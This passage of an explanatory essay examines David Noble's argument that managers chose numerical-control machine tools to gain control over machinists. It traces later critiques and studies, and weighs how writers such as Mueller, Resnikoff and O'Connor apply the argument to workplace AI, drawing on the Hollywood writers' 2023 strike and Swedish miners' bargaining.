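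This shows that a technical reason can hide another one. But Noble kept pressing two managers in one plant until they gave the answer he expected, and they were explaining how they used the machines rather than why they had bought them. The sixty sets of interviews are better evidence of what was usual.

Lewis also criticized economists who assumed that firms choose the best available machine. Early buyers had little reliable information, and machine builders often made unrealistic claims. Small firms had less time and money to investigate, so they were more likely to decide by chance or short-term needs. This agrees with Noble's point that companies often did not know whether NC would pay for itself. However, a manager who is unsure of the savings may be guessing rather than seeking control.

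### Control or profit?

MacKenzie raised a more theoretical objection to research on the labor process. He argued that employers want valorization, meaning an increase in the value of their capital, and that deskilling and direct control are only two ways of getting it. Supervisors cost money, and the method that gives managers the most control may have other serious faults.

He used Andrew Friedman's distinction between direct control and responsible autonomy. Direct control means close supervision and little responsibility for workers. Under responsible autonomy, managers give workers status and some freedom so that they will use their judgment to the firm's benefit. On this view, a profitable company could reasonably let operators edit programs, as long as doing so keeps the machines running.

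Noble had anticipated part of this objection in a footnote to his essay. If historians treat control as just another way of cutting costs, he wrote, they cannot distinguish a machine that directly produces more per hour from one that does so by reducing workers' resistance. They cannot even distinguish the second machine from a gun in the hands of company union-busters, since both investments could look the same on the balance sheet. He quoted the labor historian Jeremy Brecher, who urged historians to look behind costs for the social relations they conceal.

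That is a good answer to someone who considers only costs, but MacKenzie too insisted that costs cannot be understood apart from social relations. He cited William Lazonick's finding that prices and wages influenced the choice of spinning machines in Lancashire and New England, but that their effect depended on relations between employers and workers in each place.

The remaining disagreement between Noble and MacKenzie is over whether managers will keep control when it costs them money. Noble thought they sometimes would. He described an experiment in which workers had no foremen or punch clock, scheduled their own parts and got some training in programming. Turnover, absenteeism and scrap all fell, but the company ended the program after a few years.

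The company said the union wanted to extend the experiment to other areas and plants, and that paying the bonus there as well would cost too much. The union's business agent, a former shop steward in the program, said the company was losing control of the workforce. Either explanation could be right, because the savings from less scrap do not necessarily cover a larger bonus. One would need the company's accounts to decide between them.

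### Choice in a newer theory of automation

In *Toward a Socioeconomic Company-Level Theory of Automation at Work*, Martin Krzywdzinski (2022) made social choice a formal part of a theory of automation. He argued against the view, common among labor economists, that firms will automate a job if it consists mostly of routine tasks. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had used this approach in 2013 to estimate the probability of automating car assembly at 98 percent. But the American car industry employed 377,000 assembly workers in 2018, up from 319,800 in 2007.

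Krzywdzinski divided the problem into three questions:

- **Is automation feasible?** This depends on the complexity of the whole process and the variety of products, so a factory may be hard to automate even if each task in it is simple.
- **Which technology do managers choose?** This depends on how the company plans to make a profit and on power relations between managers and workers. Toyota, for example, prefers simple, robust equipment because it values flexibility and low costs.
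- **What happens to workers?** This depends on the technology and on how managers divide up the new tasks, which in turn reflects national systems of training and bargaining.

The phrase "social choice" recalls the title of Noble's essay, but Krzywdzinski drew the idea mainly from MacKenzie and Wajcman and related work. He cited Noble and Braverman for the assumption that managers use technology to rationalize and control work, and called this view controversial. In his theory, the assumption fits companies where managers prioritize control and workers prioritize resistance. In other companies, the two sides may form a "productivity coalition" to improve production.

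Noble saw conflict with workers as a reason for managers to automate. Krzywdzinski, however, argued that advanced automation is difficult where unions are both strong and hostile, as in the American car industry of the 1980s. Conflict could both make managers want automation and help workers obstruct it.

Hyundai comes closest to what General Electric's engineers said their customers wanted. It has had fierce disputes with its unions, and according to Krzywdzinski, its managers have consistently used technology to rely less on blue-collar workers' skills. Engineers there do all the monitoring and control work on the shop floor.

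Krzywdzinski found that German plants supplying the car industry employed a larger share of skilled workers than plants in Central and Eastern Europe with similar levels of automation. He attributed the difference to Germany's vocational training. Noble had made a similar comparison between Lynn and Kongsberg, but with the union rather than training as the main cause. All of Krzywdzinski's main examples come from the car industry, however, and he acknowledged that other industries might require changes to the theory.

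### Seventy-seven later studies

In *Automation and Work Through a Qualitative Lens*, Krzywdzinski (2026) reviewed English-language journal articles from 2000 to 2024. He started with 4,794 publications and kept 77 that used interviews, observation or historical records to study actual automation. He cited *Forces of Production* only as background, placing it in an earlier wave of research on factories.

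Krzywdzinski found no universal trend toward deskilling or upskilling. Not every study covered skill, but among those that did, reports of rising requirements were the most common:

| Studies reporting on skill requirements | Rose | Fell | Unchanged or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 26 | 10 | 15 |
| Manufacturing | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Machine operators and assemblers | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Worker participation mentioned | 8 | 1 | 7 |
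| Worker participation not mentioned | 18 | 9 | 8 |

These are counts of studies, so they do not show what share of workers gained or lost skill. Krzywdzinski recorded an increase when requirements rose for most employees, even if a small group lost skill. More skilled work is also not necessarily more interesting. Among operators and assemblers, eight studies found that tasks had become less complex and seven found that they had become more complex.

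Krzywdzinski concluded that involving workers promotes upskilling, but his counts suggest that participation may do more to protect skill than to raise it. Skill requirements rose in about half the studies whether or not the researchers mentioned participation, but they fell in only one of the 16 that mentioned it, compared with nine of the other 35. Companies willing to consult workers may also have been less inclined to deskill them in the first place.

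Several of the studies he reviewed resemble earlier disputes about NC. Small and medium-sized manufacturers in Ohio had few in-house experts, so they automated gradually and relied on skilled workers, much as Kuttner had said of job shops. At a Swedish insurance company, managers introduced a system that assigned each task to one employee and restricted access to the files, so employees could no longer help each other informally. Productivity fell, and the managers then let teams divide up the work themselves. Managers who locked the override dials on NC machines had faced similar problems.

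Krzywdzinski found less evidence about why managers automate. Few studies examined how they make such decisions, which he called the largest gap in the research. He also left out studies of algorithmic management, in which software directs or monitors people without automating the work itself, so the review does not cover some of the most obvious uses of technology for control. He did include Hanley's (2014) historical study of General Electric, the company where Noble had found his frankest witnesses. Hanley found that its managers had automated office work partly to keep unions out and strengthen their control over how the work was done.

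## How is his argument used about AI in the workplace?

Critics of workplace AI often argue, much as Noble did, that employers choose how to use a technology and then describe the result as progress. Several of these critics rely on Braverman and never mention Noble, so the resemblance does not show that they got the idea from him.

### Who cites him

Mueller makes the most direct use of the machine-tool history in *Against Automation*, a chapter of his book *Breaking Things at Work* (2021). He retells the history of numerical control (NC) as part of a longer account of workers' fights against automation. He argues that managers passed over record-playback, although it was efficient, because they wanted to take control away from machinists. From this and later cases, he concludes that automation usually rearranges human work and strengthens managers without removing the need for workers.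 He says this is equally true of "the most powerful AI".

Mueller oversimplifies the history Noble documented. He places the events during the Second World War, but John Parsons sold his idea to the Air Force in 1949. Mueller calls record-playback popular among machinists, although General Electric had not told its machinists about the project. He also doesn't mention that record-playback could not cut some aircraft parts, or that an unfinished prototype put buyers off.

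Brian Merchant quotes Noble in *Blood in the Machine*, a history of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. According to a review in the Australian magazine Overland, Merchant uses Noble's point that these workers saw technology "in the present tense", as something already changing their lives. The phrase comes from Noble's political writing and does not depend on his research into machine tools.

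Other writers start from Braverman. *Contesting the Idea of Progress* (2024), an essay by the labor historian Jason Resnikoff in New Labor Forum, applies Braverman's deskilling thesis to AI, as does John Bellamy Foster's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* (2024) in Monthly Review. Braverman is also central to *Vectors for Workers* (2025), Pasquinelli's lecture on theories of automation. None of these three cites Noble. The omission is most surprising in Pasquinelli, who wants to explain why automation "takes one form rather than another", as Noble did. The classic in the title of Jacobin's *What a Marxist Classic Can Teach Us About AI* (2024) is also Braverman's book.

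### What is there to choose?

Applied to AI, Noble's argument is that engineers and employers can build and use the technology in more than one way, and that the people with power over the workplace choose which and then present their choice as a technical necessity.

The choice may concern how a system is designed, how an employer uses it, or how quickly it is introduced. Evidence about one does not settle the others. For example, if a union delays a system for a year, that does not show engineers could have designed it differently.

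The evidence is weakest for design. MacKenzie's method requires a workable alternative, and neither Resnikoff nor Foster describes an AI system that employers rejected even though it would have left workers in control. Some critics propose alternatives. Afary (2026) reports in *AI as the Logic of Capitalist Domination* that Emily Bender and Alex Hanna want to replace all-purpose models with separate tools for particular tasks, designed with the people they affect. But a proposal is weaker evidence than a prototype, and even General Electric's prototype left room for doubt.

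Kate Crawford, whose *Atlas of AI* Afary also reviews, thinks there can be no "AI for the people" because AI is built on centralized control. If she is right, Noble's argument about design does not apply to AI, because nobody could have chosen a less centralized version. The only choice would be whether to use AI at all.

The evidence about deployment is better. *What are we building?* (Flanagan, 2026) reviews *We Are Not Machines*, by the *Financial Times* reporter Sarah O'Connor. Most of the software engineers O'Connor met welcomed AI tools, and they chose whether and how to use them. Translators had to correct machine output, which one of them compared to counting to a hundred while someone whispers random numbers. In Costa Rica, an Amazon worker checked about 1,200 ten-second videos a shift and had to be right 99.9 percent of the time.

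O'Connor attributes the engineers' freedom to their strength in the labor market. Comparing engineers with translators is less controlled than Noble's comparison of Lynn and Kongsberg, where the machines and products were similar. Engineers told O'Connor that they mainly valued solving problems, which they still did themselves, while translators valued the writing that the software took over. The two groups might therefore have felt differently about AI even with equal bargaining power.

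Horning (2023), in *‘AI’ and the quest to redefine workers’ autonomy*, argues that the phrase "artificial intelligence" makes technology seem to develop by itself, for its own reasons. Resnikoff gives two examples of what the phrase can hide. In both, a company moved work to cheaper labor and called it automation. Amazon had shops where customers could walk out without going to a cash register. Workers in India watched the video and drew up the bills by hand, although AI was supposedly doing this. Workers in the Philippines handled more than 70 percent of the orders in a drive-through system that its maker called "AI-driven".

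These examples do not show that AI in general is a disguise for outsourcing. Resnikoff goes further and writes that AI is "not a revolutionary technology", which is hard to defend now that models can complete whole programming tasks by themselves. But his argument does not depend on this claim, because employers could have choices about a revolutionary technology too.

### Resistance in the present

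In *Progress without People*, Noble (1995) discusses what workers should do about these choices. In the first part, a series of three articles from 1983, he argues that unions and the left had accepted their opponents' idea of progress. They discussed the abundance that machines would bring, or better machines that someone might design one day, while workers were losing jobs and control to the equipment arriving at their workplaces.

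He took the Luddites as his model. Following historians such as Eric Hobsbawm, he argued that they were fighting unemployment, wage cuts and factory discipline, not machinery itself. He also found a parallel to his own research among the weavers of Bolton, who declared in 1834 that the chief advantage of power looms was closer control of the work, not lower cost. The inventor J. H. Sadler proposed a hand loom that would have preserved their skills. The parallel has a familiar weakness, because it relies on the weavers' view of their employers' motives rather than on evidence from the employers.

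Noble defended sabotage, including that of the *Washington Post* pressmen who disabled all nine of the paper's presses in 1975. He also admitted that their action was doomed, since they fought alone and lost both the strike and their union. Most of his more successful examples are organized refusals:

- City employees in Bergen, Norway, won a halt to new computer systems until management gave them a long-term plan. The specialists who designed the systems supported them.
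- Clerical workers at a business school in Copenhagen won the right to reject any new system after a three-month trial, and they used it to keep out new office equipment.
- Shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace in Britain held up computer-aided design and manufacturing for nearly a year at some sites and for eighteen months at one. They wanted company-wide negotiations and did not get them, but they did get several good local agreements.

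These workers gained time or a veto, which shows that the pace of adoption was negotiable, but none of them changed the design of a machine.

Noble also suggested tests for deciding which technologies to oppose. One was whether a system reduced people's freedom and control without any compensating benefit, economic or otherwise. Another was whether it was profitable but destructive for society as a whole. He wanted employers to prepare "employee impact statements", like environmental impact statements, before introducing new methods, so that the burden of proof would fall on them.

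The main objection to this argument goes back to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, who sympathized with the machine breakers but argued that workers who refuse machinery will lose all their jobs to competitors who accept it. Noble replied that companies now modernize and then move the work abroad anyway. This is a good reason to doubt that accepting the machines is safe, but it does not show that refusing them saves jobs.

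One of Noble's own examples supports Ricardo. Lucas workers in Birmingham realized that if they alone refused a machine, the company would install it at another site. So they let management bring it in, then stopped anyone from using it or taking it away. In his 1994 preface to the book, Noble called the hope behind the original articles "vain".

A reviewer of *Progress without People* in *Canadian Book Review Annual* complained that Noble treated any attempt to turn resistance into a political program as a sellout. This is partly unfair, because Noble thought alternative designs were essential, but only if workers were prepared to strike for them. He did decline to write a program for labor, because he thought intellectuals had done too much of that already.

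### Refuse, bargain or redesign?

Mueller is the closest to this position among recent writers on AI. A reviewer in boundary 2 describes his book as a manifesto that finds Luddism in workers' struggles across centuries.

Resnikoff wants much of what Noble wanted. He argues that workers should be able to say "No" to new machines without thinking of themselves as obstacles to progress. Interviewed by Checa in *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress*, he said "I'm not a Luddite" and welcomed machines that make work safer. He wants unions to negotiate over technology and to seek the power to veto it. Noble told Shorrock and Selvaggio that he did not call himself a neo-Luddite either.

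As Afary describes Bender and Hanna's "strategic refusal", people who worry about the dangers of AI should not use it or supply it with data. But an employee who avoids chatbots does not stop the company from installing one. By contrast, the refusals Noble described worked, when they did, because workers acted together in a place where the employer needed them.

Foster, by contrast, writes that today's struggles are not directed against AI itself. Following Braverman, he argues that machines can reunite tasks that employers had divided, so that under socialism workers could run the whole process. Noble had criticized socialists for this view because it postpones any objection to the machines until after a political victory. Merchant's book describes the same dispute among the Luddites. John Booth said that machinery could be a blessing in a differently organized society, and George Mellor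 asked what use such sermons were to starving men.

Noble told Shorrock and Selvaggio that workers would need a social revolution before they could develop their own technology. Even then, he said, engineers would have to unlearn a century of designing machines to reduce skill.

### The Hollywood writers and the Swedish miners

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American screenwriters, bargained over AI in 2023. Resnikoff reports that it first set out to reject large language models completely. The studios could have saved money by generating a draft with AI, calling it "source material", and hiring a writer to revise it at a lower rate. Resnikoff expected the studios to divide the job between people who write prompts and people who polish the results.

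The writers struck for 148 days, with support from actors, the Teamsters and the United Auto Workers. According to Flanagan, under the contract that followed, writers controlled when AI was used, and AI output could not count as source material. Studios could still use the technology, but they could no longer save money by paying writers as revisers.

This is good evidence that deployment was negotiable. The same models were available before and after the strike, but who could decide to use them changed, and so did what a studio gained by using them.

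The agreement does not cover how AI companies design their models. Resnikoff calls it a "half measure" that protects only credits and pay. The writers were able to change the terms, but neither he nor Flanagan reports what happened to the number of writing jobs afterward, so it is unclear from their accounts whether the writers saved jobs.

O'Connor also describes underground miners in Sweden who negotiated over self-driving trucks and loaders. They worried that digital monitoring introduced for safety would become a way to discipline them and speed up the work, and they reached terms that satisfied both sides. About 70 percent of workers in Sweden belong to unions, which bargain nationally, by sector and locally. Miners who lose their jobs receive 80 percent of their previous earnings. One miner said of the autonomous truck, "We send him away, then we send him back," whereas Amazon workers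 told O'Connor that when the robot moves, "you have to move with the robot".

Noble's disappointment with the Norwegian technology agreements is a reason for caution. He pointed out that workers at the plant he had visited had never opposed any piece of equipment. By his standard, whether the Swedish miners could have refused the trucks would matter more than whether they were consulted.

### Where the machine-tool comparison breaks down

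Most employers who use AI buy a general-purpose model that they did not design, just as most shops bought NC machines that they did not design. The Air Force influenced the design of the machines through its orders, and smaller firms took what the builders offered. Noble's argument about design therefore applies mainly to AI developers and their largest customers, while his argument about use applies to everyone else.

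A historian testing the argument about design would need to know whom the developers consulted and what they rejected. Noble had that kind of evidence. He told Shorrock and Selvaggio that the engineers at MIT could have called the machinists' unions at any point in seven years, but talked only to managers and the Air Force.

General-purpose models may also give workers more control than early NC did, because an office worker can instruct a language model in ordinary sentences, while an NC program required a trained programmer. In this respect AI is more like computer numerical control (CNC). But an employer can restrict access to a model, just as managers at Lynn locked their CNC controls.

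Competition probably limits employers more now than it limited the aircraft companies when the Air Force paid for their NC machines. Resnikoff told Checa that even managers who dislike new technology feel pressure not to fall behind. This pressure is weaker where a union bargains with a whole industry, as the screenwriters did, because a studio that accepts the terms does not have to compete with rivals that have rejected them, though it can still lose work to producers in other countries.

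The most important difference between AI and NC machines is how much of a job AI can do. NC operators kept control of their pace largely because the machines made mistakes that only a machinist could fix. Noble knew this advantage was temporary, and warned in 1983 that labor's opportunity would end once companies had worked the bugs out of their new systems. Where AI can do a whole job reliably, employers no longer depend on workers to correct its mistakes.

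Mueller's confidence that human labor will remain necessary rests partly on the economist David Autor's 2015 argument that programmers cannot automate what workers know but cannot put into words. This limited NC because someone had to write out every instruction. It limits machine learning much less, since a model learns from examples.

Learning from examples also makes AI resemble record-playback, because in both methods the machine learns from a skilled person's performance instead of a programmer's instructions. Pasquinelli argues that AI models extract small tasks from people's work and then automate them. He does not mention record-playback, so the comparison is an inference from his account.

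A shop with record-playback needed a machinist again for every new part, but a model trained on millions of translations can translate a document no translator has seen. The people whose work it learned from usually have no say in its use. AI can therefore copy workers' skill without leaving them the control that record-playback would have left to machinists.

*Progress without People* contains an early version of this complaint. Noble quotes John Baker, a former leader of an Australian postal and telecommunications union. In 1979 Baker objected that owners were building the skills and knowledge of millions of workers into machines that then put them out of work.

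Pasquinelli thinks AI still depends on people, because models get worse when developers train them on text from other models. But a general need for new human writing gives an individual translator little bargaining power. He also claims that training on model-written text is already hurting models' performance, which is hard to reconcile with how much they have kept improving.

### What can employment figures show?

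Noble himself pointed out that average unemployment in Canada had risen in every decade of the computer age, from 2.7 percent in the 1940s to about 11 percent in the early 1990s. He blamed this largely on technology and thought recessions had little to do with it. But the rate later fell by about half while computers continued to spread, so these figures are weak evidence that computers caused the rise.

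Even an accurate count of the jobs lost to AI would not show whether employers had an alternative. Hiring might fall by the same amount whether managers preferred replacing workers to assisting them or competitors had left them no other way to stay in business.

Employment can also grow while work gets worse. Resnikoff writes that when companies introduced computers to reduce their clerical payrolls, they ended up with more clerical workers, in jobs that were faster and more monotonous. He also cites a study in which call-center workers with AI handled 14.2 percent more calls than colleagues without it. He suspects that such productivity gains come from making people work faster or from shifting tasks to workers outside the study, but the 14.2 percent figure is not enough to distinguish these causes from useful help by the AI.

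A better test would follow Noble's comparison of Lynn and Kongsberg. Researchers could compare employers that use the same model for similar work but have different rules about who may overrule it, looking at whom they hire, what they pay and how much they produce.
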